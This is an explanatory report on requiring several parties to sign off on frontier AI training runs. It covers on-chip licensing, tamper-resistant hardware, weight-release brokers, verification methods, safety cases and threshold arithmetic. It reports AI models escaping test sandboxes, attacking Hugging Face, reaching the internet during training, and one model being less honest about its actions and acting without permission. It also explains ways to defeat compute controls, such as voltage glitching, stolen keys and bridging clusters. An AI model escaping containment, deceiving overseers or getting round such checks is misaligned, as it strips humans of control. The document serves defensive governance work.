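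According to Ansari, a chip in the RAND scheme falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A's 40,000 chips would then do the work of 400, and the 13-week run would take 25 years. The chips in Petrie's 2024 design stop completely. If an approver is late, A might still be able to save the state of the run at 1% performance, whereas a complete stop would lose all the work since the last saved copy.

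Petrie's design relies on security functions that many chips already have. Secure boot lets the chip start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up to prevent the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the licence check. The chip also needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Nvidia's description of the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has suitable memory.

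A chip might burn a one-time fuse for each licence, but it may not have many to spare. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds are unused, and weekly licences for five years would take 260. If a chip has fewer, the approvers would have to issue longer licences and wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

The licence check would stop ordinary thieves and smugglers, whose chips would soon run out of licences, but somebody with the right equipment could defeat it. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that altered firmware passes. Other attackers might tamper with the meter, or exploit a flaw in signed firmware on chips that were never patched. Petrie expects the physical attacks to be difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

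The manufacturer's own key is a more basic weakness for joint approval. The approvers' public keys are part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or somebody who steals its key, could release a version that ignores the approvers. Nvidia, for example, could enable a run without the three of five approvals it is supposed to need. Closing this gap would require the chip to demand a quorum for firmware updates too, as Petrie and Aarne propose for the guarantee processor.

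Companies have sold products that work in a similar way. Nvidia licenses software that divides a graphics chip among several virtual desktops. Without a licence, the chip runs at full capacity for 20 minutes and then performs worse. Intel On Demand, which Ansari says RAND cited as a precedent, required buyers of some server processors to pay for extra functions already in the hardware. It seems to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says its code was archived in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature and that the feature's web pages have disappeared. HotHardware attributes the apparent shutdown to the scheme's unpopularity, which would make it more a commercial failure than a technical one.

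### Circuits spread through the chip

An attacker can defeat a firmware check by making a single signature test give the wrong result. Petrie's 2025 design removes this weak point by placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block generates its own challenge, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a simple function the chip needs, such as sending data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If the block has no allowance, it stops performing this function and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging their functions.

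The blocks take up little chip area. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures, a widely used type, needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie therefore allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The approvers would have to handle many more challenges, however. With 10,000 blocks on each of A's 40,000 chips, every renewal would involve 400 million challenges. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes at each renewal, but 10,000 challenges of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. Either amount would have to leave the building, which may worry operators who keep their chips disconnected from outside networks. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links for bringing licences into such data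 centres, but those links only suit licences with serial numbers, because a challenge has to be sent out of the data centre.

Petrie designed the blocks to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Editing the circuits with a focused ion beam would be difficult because the features on a modern AI chip are smaller than most of these tools can resolve, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits. An attack that disturbs the voltage would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, which could check their licences at random times. A state would be harder to resist because it may have had people inside the companies that designed or made the chip. Petrie recommends that auditors check the final design and take apart a random sample of finished chips. They would also have to confirm that no route through the chip avoids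 the blocks.

Stolen keys or a broken signature scheme would defeat every block at once, so Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography might hold 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret, and so about 25 of the next 50 bits. Guessing the other 25 would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

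Blocks of this kind are hard to combine with joint approval, because anyone who knows the secret bits can issue a licence alone. The approvers would have to divide the secret among themselves and reassemble parts of it every month.

For the blocks that do check signatures, Petrie would hardwire the public keys into the chip so that nobody can alter them, which also prevents adding a new approver's key. If the chip counts separate signatures, A, B, C, D and E remain the only possible approvers for as long as it is in use. If three of them lose their keys, every chip stops permanently. Petrie lists the deliberate destruction of keys as an attack and recommends keeping backups in several places. A divided key would avoid tying the chip to these five approvers, but the ECDSA circuit can't check FROST's Schnorr signatures, so the designer would have to change the circuit or use another threshold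 scheme.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor can switch an AI chip on or off. In the design they favour, it also controls an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through. The interlock could be a modified version of the network card that connects the chip to the rest of the cluster, so engineers might be able to add it to existing machines.

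From this position the processor can enforce an approval that covers particular chips. A first declares which chips will exchange data. The guarantee processors then ask an outside authority for permission and receive a certificate listing the public keys of the approved chips. Each processor encrypts its outgoing data and gives the decryption key only to the processors on that list. If the certificate required three signatures, A could not add a 40,001st chip without a quorum, because the new chip could not read the others' data.

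The processors can also enforce a limit on the amount of computing that goes into a model. In Petrie and Aarne's method, every processor keeps a table with a separate entry for each chip whose work could have influenced its data. It sends the table along with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher of the two values for each chip. This avoids counting the same work twice, which could happen with a single running total. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added this to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The table for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. If the approvers had signed for 10²⁶ FLOP, the processors could stop the run once the entries added up to that number.

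A might save the half-trained model, wipe the tables and load it again as a new run. To prevent this, the processors would accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had vouched for it or a set time had passed. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit and a three-month delay. A developer would then need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

All of this depends on the enclosure, since an attacker who can reach the processor may be able to replace it or read its secret keys. The enclosure's wall could contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the device detected a breach, it would erase its keys or destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge. The processor could also derive a key from tiny irregularities in the mesh, so that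 any damage to the mesh would change the key.

AI chips are hard to seal in a box. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Technicians also can't open the box for repairs. One enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but a single breach would expose every chip inside.

Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four tamper-responding devices on the market held the highest rating under FIPS-140, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, and that nobody had publicly broken them. But they think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. A simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough if inspectors visited regularly and the approvers could respond to a violation in time. It would not stop A from breaking the seals and finishing the run before the next visit.

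### Cost and readiness

The proponents of these designs have estimated some of the costs and timescales, but nobody has tested the estimates by building the hardware.

| Where the check sits | Estimated cost | Estimated time to deploy | Known working versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | No published estimate, needs only software | No published estimate | Access controls in daily use, none with joint signatures |
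| Firmware of existing chips | No published estimate, needs no new hardware | 3 months for a proof of concept, within a year for deployment | Commercial licensing of other products |
| Security blocks | 0.5% of chip area | Several years | None |
| Guarantee processor | $10–100 million to develop, plus 0.5–3% of computing power to encrypt links between chips | 2–4 years if easy to add to existing machines, otherwise 3.7–7.9 years | A prototype that measures power use |

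Petrie's estimate for firmware assumes that the chip maker helps. Petrie thinks the firmware would be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some products in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of computation it is running.

Petrie and Aarne's longer range for the guarantee processor is how long it would take chips with this hardware to replace those without it at the frontier. It is the sum of one to four years to change the leading designs and Epoch AI's 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete at the frontier. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, the check would cover frontier training some time between late 2030 and late 2034. Security blocks would take a similar time, because they also need a new chip design.

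The prototype in the last row was the only FlexHEG hardware that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025. A year later, Ansari still cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes, and rated both the security blocks and the guarantee processor as needing research and development. A government that wanted joint approval in 2027 would have to rely on schedulers and firmware.

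### Locking a finished model

Enforcing approval to deploy a model requires a different mechanism from enforcing approval to train it, because running a model takes far fewer chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. To control deployment through operating licences, approvers would have to require licences for even small groups of chips. They could instead keep the model's weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to approved hardware.

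In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to let a developer send weights to a customer's data centre without giving up control over them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the customer's software obtains the key to decrypt the weights. The software first requests a single-use challenge from a server called a key broker. The customer's processor (and the AI chip, if the developer requires it) then signs an attestation that ties this challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a fresh encryption key for the reply. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the hardware's certificates are still valid, and compares the evidence with the developer's conditions. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this copy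 of the software can open.

OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder for the key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip, so they show only that the code follows the protocol's logic. A developer has to run a separate test on a particular machine to find out whether it protects the weights.

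In this exchange a single broker makes the decision. To extend it to a k-of-n rule, the approvers could divide the decryption key with Shamir's method, and each could run a broker that holds one share. The customer's software would send evidence to every broker. Each broker would check the evidence independently and send back its share, encrypted so that only that software could read it. Under a three-of-five rule, any three shares would be enough to reconstruct the key, so two brokers could be offline.

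Here the software has to rebuild the key to decrypt the weights, which brings back the risk that Shamir sharing carries for signatures. Anybody who extracts the key from one approved machine can decrypt every copy of the weights that uses it, and requiring more approvers would not help. The approvers could refuse a machine's next request, but they could not take back a copied key. The attestations are open to a related attack. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the approved hardware or from an attacker who has extracted that hardware's signing key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem.

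A joint release gate would also have to stop the developer from deploying its own model too early, whereas an OPAQUE executive says the standard is meant to protect "the model from the customer". If A trains the model on ordinary chips, it has the unencrypted weights and needs nobody's key to deploy them. To prevent this, the training hardware would have to encrypt the weights before they leave it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the guarantee processor do this, with decryption possible only on other approved devices. The broker's side of the gate could therefore be ready years before the hardware needed to make it binding on A.

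### Old chips, split runs and links between chips

Most of these designs do not cover chips that customers already own. Security blocks have to be built into a chip from the start, so older chips can only get a licence check through new firmware, or possibly a guarantee processor added to the machine. The chips' owners would have to cooperate with either. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law, or that buyers who refuse it lose their warranty or easy access to new chips. An updated chip could then attest that it no longer accepts the old firmware.

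Such pressure works only on owners the authorities can find. Barnett expects new production to be much easier to track than chips already sold. Smuggled chips leave few records, and states may keep some chips in military data centres or stockpile them before an agreement takes effect. Most AI computing power is now in a few large data centres, but the rest could still be enough for a large run, and a hidden cluster of 40,000 older chips would not need any signatures to operate.

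A developer could also split a run among several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly exchange the average of their adjustments to the weights. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing, because a chip subject to licensing needs a licence wherever it is. But A could still mislead the approvers, for example by submitting four applications for 10,000 chips each when all four clusters are training the same model.

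The guarantee processors might expose this, because adjustments from another cluster would count as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of even a few seconds might be a serious obstacle to unauthorised exchanges between parallel runs. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as a bridge between clusters. This would be much cheaper than defeating a licence check, which would require attacking every chip. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that competent developers might evade the providers.

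The last limit is in confidential computing, which attested training records and key release both depend on. It has to protect the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves, because a large model's weights and intermediate results constantly travel over those connections. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the H100 has hardware to encrypt the link between one AI chip and its host computer, but protecting several chips together would probably require similar hardware for NVLink, the faster connection between Nvidia's chips.

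Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips. This may be out of date, because Ansari's source is a report from a year earlier by Petrie and colleagues, who also wrote that Nvidia had suggested it would add the function in its next generation. Even if Nvidia has added it, protecting a few chips in one machine would be enough for key release but not for training records. An attested record of A's run would need protection across all 40,000 chips, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

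## What the approvers sign and what they can check

A valid signature shows that somebody used B's key to approve a particular message, but not that anyone at B read the message or understood the run. The signatures therefore protect against a dangerous run only if the message describes the run precisely and the approvers can check that description without relying on A.

### What a request has to specify

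No published design appears to set out what an approval request for a training run should contain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* comes closest. It lists things that outsiders might verify, including how much computing power a developer has and where it is, what data goes into training, and whether the developer follows its declared procedures. A request that held A to its plan would need more detail, roughly as follows.

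| Entry in the request | What A could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Request number and expiry date | Reuse the approval for a second run, or start a year late on outdated evidence |
| Hash of the starting weights, if any | Continue training a model that the approvers have never assessed |
| Hashes of the training code and settings | Switch to another training method |
| Hashes of the data, or of the tasks and scoring programs | Add material on, say, breaking into computers |
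| Compute ceiling for each stage of training | Spend what is left over from one stage on another |
| Identity numbers of the chips, and the site | Move the run to a building that inspectors can't enter |
| Changes that A may make alone | Present a new run as a correction to the old one |
| Evaluation points | Finish training before anyone tests the model |

An exact list of code and chips is awkward in a 13-week run, because engineers fix bugs and replace failed chips as they go, and even a one-character fix changes the code's hash. If every fix needed three signatures, the run would keep stopping. The request could instead let A replace up to 2% of the chips with others at the same site, and correct errors in the code as long as it logs each change for C to review. A new source of data or a connection to the internet would need a new quorum.

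### How an approved run becomes a different one

Suppose the only details in the request are that A will train "a general-purpose language model" with up to 10²⁶ FLOP on 40,000 listed chips by the end of June 2027. A, B and D sign. For about ten weeks A trains the model to predict text, as the others expected. This stage, called pre-training, uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A then switches to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A's tasks include breaking into test networks and working for days without supervision.

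The remaining 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is as much as Belfield's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. The finished model may have abilities that B and D never considered, but A would still pass a licence check because it used the approved chips, stayed under the ceiling and met the deadline.

A separate ceiling for each stage would prevent this, but A could then finish the approved run and do the reinforcement learning later, as a new run too small to need approval. So the rule also has to count the computation that went into the starting weights. For reinforcement learning, the approvers would have to ask for hashes of the tasks and the scoring programs, because the model produces much of its own training material and that material can't be hashed in advance.

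Proposals for compute limits have mostly concentrated on pre-training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, though they grant that future agreements may have to cover later stages. Developers can produce several finished models from one pre-trained model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An approver whose consent covered only the base model would have no say in any of the models built from it.

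New evidence can also emerge after the approvers have signed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The request therefore needs evaluation points. For example, A might have to save a copy of the model after every 10²⁵ FLOP and wait for test results before continuing.

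### Secrecy

A would want to keep several entries in the table secret. Its code and choice of data are valuable to competitors, and a foreign military could use the location of its chips to plan an attack. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive strategic and commercial information as a risk of compute governance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location or capacity can reveal more than they seem to. In the example, D regulates A's foreign rivals, and D's government may regard A's model as a weapon.

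Hashes let A commit to the contents of a file without disclosing them. D can keep the hash of A's dataset and, if a dispute arises, demand the dataset and check that its hash matches. For short entries such as a number of chips, A would have to add a random number before hashing, since D could otherwise hash every plausible number until one matched. But as long as A doesn't disclose the files, D has approved only a string of 64 characters and knows only what others have told it about the contents.

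OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors give some idea of how much a developer will disclose. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or for reasons of security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

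Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI chose to work with these assessors, and A would probably show less to a rival state's regulator.

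Employees could fill some of the gaps in what approvers can check. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for a wide range of claims. But employees who talk to outsiders may risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company denied any link to their safety concerns, while the researchers warned that the firings could discourage others from speaking openly.

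### Inspection, measurement and proof

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe visits to count the chips in a data centre, with security cameras to make sure that none are removed. This would confirm A's entries for chips and site, if A lets the inspectors in.

Finding out what the chips did is harder. A would have to keep a register of every job, and inspectors would re-run a sample of the work and compare the results. Suppose A divides its run into 1,000 segments and saves the weights after each one. If 50 segments contain undeclared work, inspectors who re-run 60 at random have a probability of about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, of catching at least one. If only ten do, the probability drops to about 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. The inspectors would need 6% of the run's computing power, in a data centre that A trusts with its code and whose results the approvers trust.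 Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

The register also has to be nearly complete. A's run takes about 87 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 5% would still be enough for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of unknown work, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Attested measurements require less access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing machines and that would sign their own readings. Approvers could use the readings to confirm that 40,000 chips ran at full power for 13 weeks and exchanged data as a single cluster would, but not to determine what the chips were computing. A switch to reinforcement learning might change the power or traffic readings, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from power readings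 when a state is trying to disguise it.

Confidential computing would suit the evaluation points better. A and D could agree on a testing program and run it on A's model and D's secret questions, so that both learned only the score. The hardware could also confirm that the tested copy was the one in training. The Board doubts that this secrecy would hold against every state. Confidential computing is also not yet proven for the training run itself.

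A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Narrow claims are quick to prove. For example, A could commit to the total computation in its plan and prove, in a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, that the hidden number is below 10²⁶. The proof would be just as valid if A had committed to a false number, so it becomes useful when the number comes from a meter that the approvers trust. A can then prove that the reading is under the ceiling without revealing it.

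In principle, A could also prove that the approved code, run on the approved data, produces the final weights. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training itself. If it took 1,000 times as much, A's 40,000 chips would need 250 years to prove their 13 weeks of training. No proof of this kind is publicly known for a frontier run. Scher and Thiergart use "zero-knowledge" more loosely, for any check that leaks no secrets, such as having a mutually trusted AI system examine a model and report only its verdict. This would cover more complex claims, but the approvers would have to trust the AI system.

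In 2026, the approvers could establish the number of chips, their location and their approximate use, as long as A cooperated. They could also re-run parts of the training to check them against A's account. These checks would not establish whether the run is safe, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models.

### Safety cases as evidence

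Other industries use safety cases for such questions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a safety case, but they use compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety is still poorly understood.

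In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, the developer should provide three kinds of evidence. On alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), it should review the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. On containment, it should repeatedly attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and fix any gaps. On monitoring, it should have a live system that detects misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans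 to make training AI models safer* reports that the company also recommends storing records of the model's actions where nobody can later edit them. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, so this part of the system fails closed.

The guidelines also cover who judges the case, according to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run, so this is a 3-of-3 rule, and all three approvers work for the developer. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with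 an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

The outside assessors can see some of this evidence. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce receives documents from the safety cases. They report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to train.

An approver would have good reason to check more than the company's own summary. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, describes two employees who warned that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly for the models to come out on time. Models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously.

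A safety case can also become wrong within a day. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. If B had approved that run on 19 September because the model could not get online, the reason for B's approval would have been false the next day.

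B, C, D and E could ask A to include the hashes of the safety case and the dissenting report in the request, so that A could not later replace either document. They could also list the claims their consent depends on and make the approval lapse if any of those claims fails. OpenAI's guidelines already call for a plan to pause all affected runs at once if a new problem invalidates a safety case. The approvers would still need their own access to the records, because A might be slow to tell them that a claim had failed.

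### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which kept funds in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

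The attackers had targeted Safe, which supplied the wallet software and the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. They had not stolen any of the signers' keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* traces the attack to a Safe developer's machine, which the thieves reached by deceiving people. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that somebody added malicious code to a file behind the page on 19 February, two days before the theft. The code altered transactions during signing, but only those from particular addresses, including one of Bybit's. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call*.

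The wallet had enough valid signatures, so it executed the transaction, as its rule required. A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed too. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that the signers likely relied on a single interface. The firm recommends that signers compute the transaction's hash with a separate program on a separate, secure computer and compare it, byte by byte, with the hash shown on the device that holds their key.

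The same precaution would work for a training run. If A's website showed B and D a request to train a modest language model while their devices signed the hash of a different request, both signatures would be valid and the chips would start. B and D should each download the full request, compute its hash on their own machines with software from different suppliers, and read the copy whose hash matches the one they are about to sign.

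### Approvers who rely on the same source

Matching hashes show only that B and D are signing the document they have read. The document may still be misleading, and few regulators could find a dangerous setting in a large body of training code. Most would probably rely on C, the auditor. If B, D and E all sign because C's report is favourable, all four signatures rest on one assessment. If C worked only from records that A selected, that assessment is largely A's own. Extra signatures then still make it harder to steal enough keys, but they do little to catch a mistake in the report, because everyone who relied on it will repeat it.

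Weekly licences could make the approval look better supported than it is. If B has a server sign them automatically, they are not evidence that anyone at B looked at the run again.

The approvers could divide the checking. D might choose which segments to re-run, E might inspect the site, and B might interview staff whom A had not selected. Each could also sign a short statement of what it had checked and which claims it had taken on trust. With counted signatures, each approver can easily attach its statement to its approval, but with FROST the statements would need separate signatures.

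Even separate teams may depend on the same tools. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Approvers with 13 weeks of training records to read would face the same pressure to use AI agents. If they all used the same AI model, they could all miss the same problem. If that model came from A, they would also be relying on the developer again.

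## How the number of required signatures affects security and availability

Requiring more of the five approvers to sign makes it harder for a thief or a dishonest group to collect enough signatures, but it also makes an absence more likely to stop the run.

### Approving and blocking

If a training run needs signatures from k of n approvers, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by not signing. The number needed to approve a run and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is six when there are five approvers.

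| Rule | Approvers who can approve | Approvers who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Each row of the table requires one more approver for a false approval than the row above it, and one fewer to block a run. The designer can raise both numbers only by adding approvers. A 4-of-7 rule, for example, requires four approvers to approve a run and four to block it.

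The designer can also start from the failures that the system has to survive. Suppose that up to f approvers are dishonest. They might sign a dangerous run, or refuse to sign an acceptable one. Another a approvers are honest but absent. The rule then has to meet two conditions:

- The dishonest approvers can't approve a run by themselves, so k ≥ f + 1.
- The approvers who are both honest and present can approve a run without anyone else, so n − f − a ≥ k.

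Together, these give n − f − a ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 2f + a + 1.

Tolerating one dishonest approver and one absent approver takes at least four approvers, with any two able to approve a run (a 2-of-4 rule). With five approvers, a 3-of-5 rule tolerates any two failures, whether dishonesty, absence or one of each. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two failures can block an acceptable run, but forcing a dangerous one through would take four dishonest approvers.

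The condition k ≥ f + 1 guarantees only that at least one honest approver has signed. This gives little protection if a misleading request or a doctored web page can fool an honest approver, as happened to Bybit's signers. To require at least h honest signatures on every approval, the designer must set k to at least f + h and n to at least 2f + a + h. With one dishonest approver, one absent approver and two required honest signatures, the minimum is a 3-of-5 rule.

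### Two approvals that conflict

A low threshold can also let two conflicting requests through. Suppose five approvers, A to E, have agreed that A may carry out only one frontier run in the first half of 2027. A sends one plan to B and C and a different plan to D and E, and signs both itself. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each plan has three valid signatures. If A has chips at two sites that don't communicate, it can start both runs, although B, C, D and E each signed only once.

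Any two quorums of k approvers drawn from a group of n must share at least 2k − n members, because the quorums have 2k places and only n approvers are available. Two conflicting requests can both pass if that many approvers are willing to sign both. Under 3-of-5, the minimum overlap is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so one such approver is enough. Under 4-of-5, three are needed. Under 2-of-5, the formula gives −1, so two separate pairs could approve conflicting plans without anyone signing twice.

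To rule this out when f approvers are dishonest, the overlap has to be at least f + 1. Combining this with k ≤ n − f − a gives

n ≥ 3f + 2a + 1.

Tolerating both one dishonest approver and one absentee raises the minimum number of approvers from four to six, with four signatures required. An easier precaution is a shared list of requests that every approver checks before signing. B and C would then see the plan that A had sent to D and E. The overlap between groups of signers also determines whether two groups can extend the same operating licence on different terms.

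### Putting probabilities on the rules

These formulas count failures but don't include their probabilities. Nobody has measured those probabilities for AI approvers, so the following figures are illustrative assumptions. Each time A needs a signature, each approver has a 5% chance of being absent. Each also has a 2% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker can get its signature on any request. All these chances are independent.

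The chance that at least k of the n approvers are present is the sum of

C(n, i) × 0.95ⁱ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ⁱ

for every i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. For 4-of-5, all five are present with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77.38%. Exactly four are present with a probability of 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 20.36%. The total is 97.74%. Replacing 0.95 with 0.02 and 0.05 with 0.98 gives the chance that an attacker controls a quorum.

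| Rule | Chance that a quorum is present | Chance of a compromised quorum | The same chance as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 125,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 840 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4-of-5 | 97.7% | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5-of-5 | 77.4% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 310 million |

The 4-of-5 rule is more available and more secure than 3-of-3. It still works when one approver is absent, so it fails to produce a quorum 2.3% of the time instead of 14.3%. An attacker must compromise four approvers instead of three, which makes a compromised quorum ten times less likely.

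This advantage doesn't depend on the exact figures. If q is the chance that one approver is compromised, an attacker's chance of compromising enough approvers is q³ under 3-of-3 and 5q⁴ − 4q⁵ under 4-of-5. The chance is lower under 4-of-5 whenever q is below 25%. By the same algebra, 4-of-5 is more likely than 3-of-3 to have enough approvers present as long as each approver is absent less than 75% of the time.

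Choosing between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 is harder because the fourth signature makes a compromised quorum about 99 times less likely but a missing quorum about 20 times more likely. The difference in availability grows if A needs a new quorum every week. If absences in different weeks are independent, A's chance of completing 13 weekly renewals without a miss is 98.5% under 3-of-5, 74% under 4-of-5 and 14% under 3-of-3.

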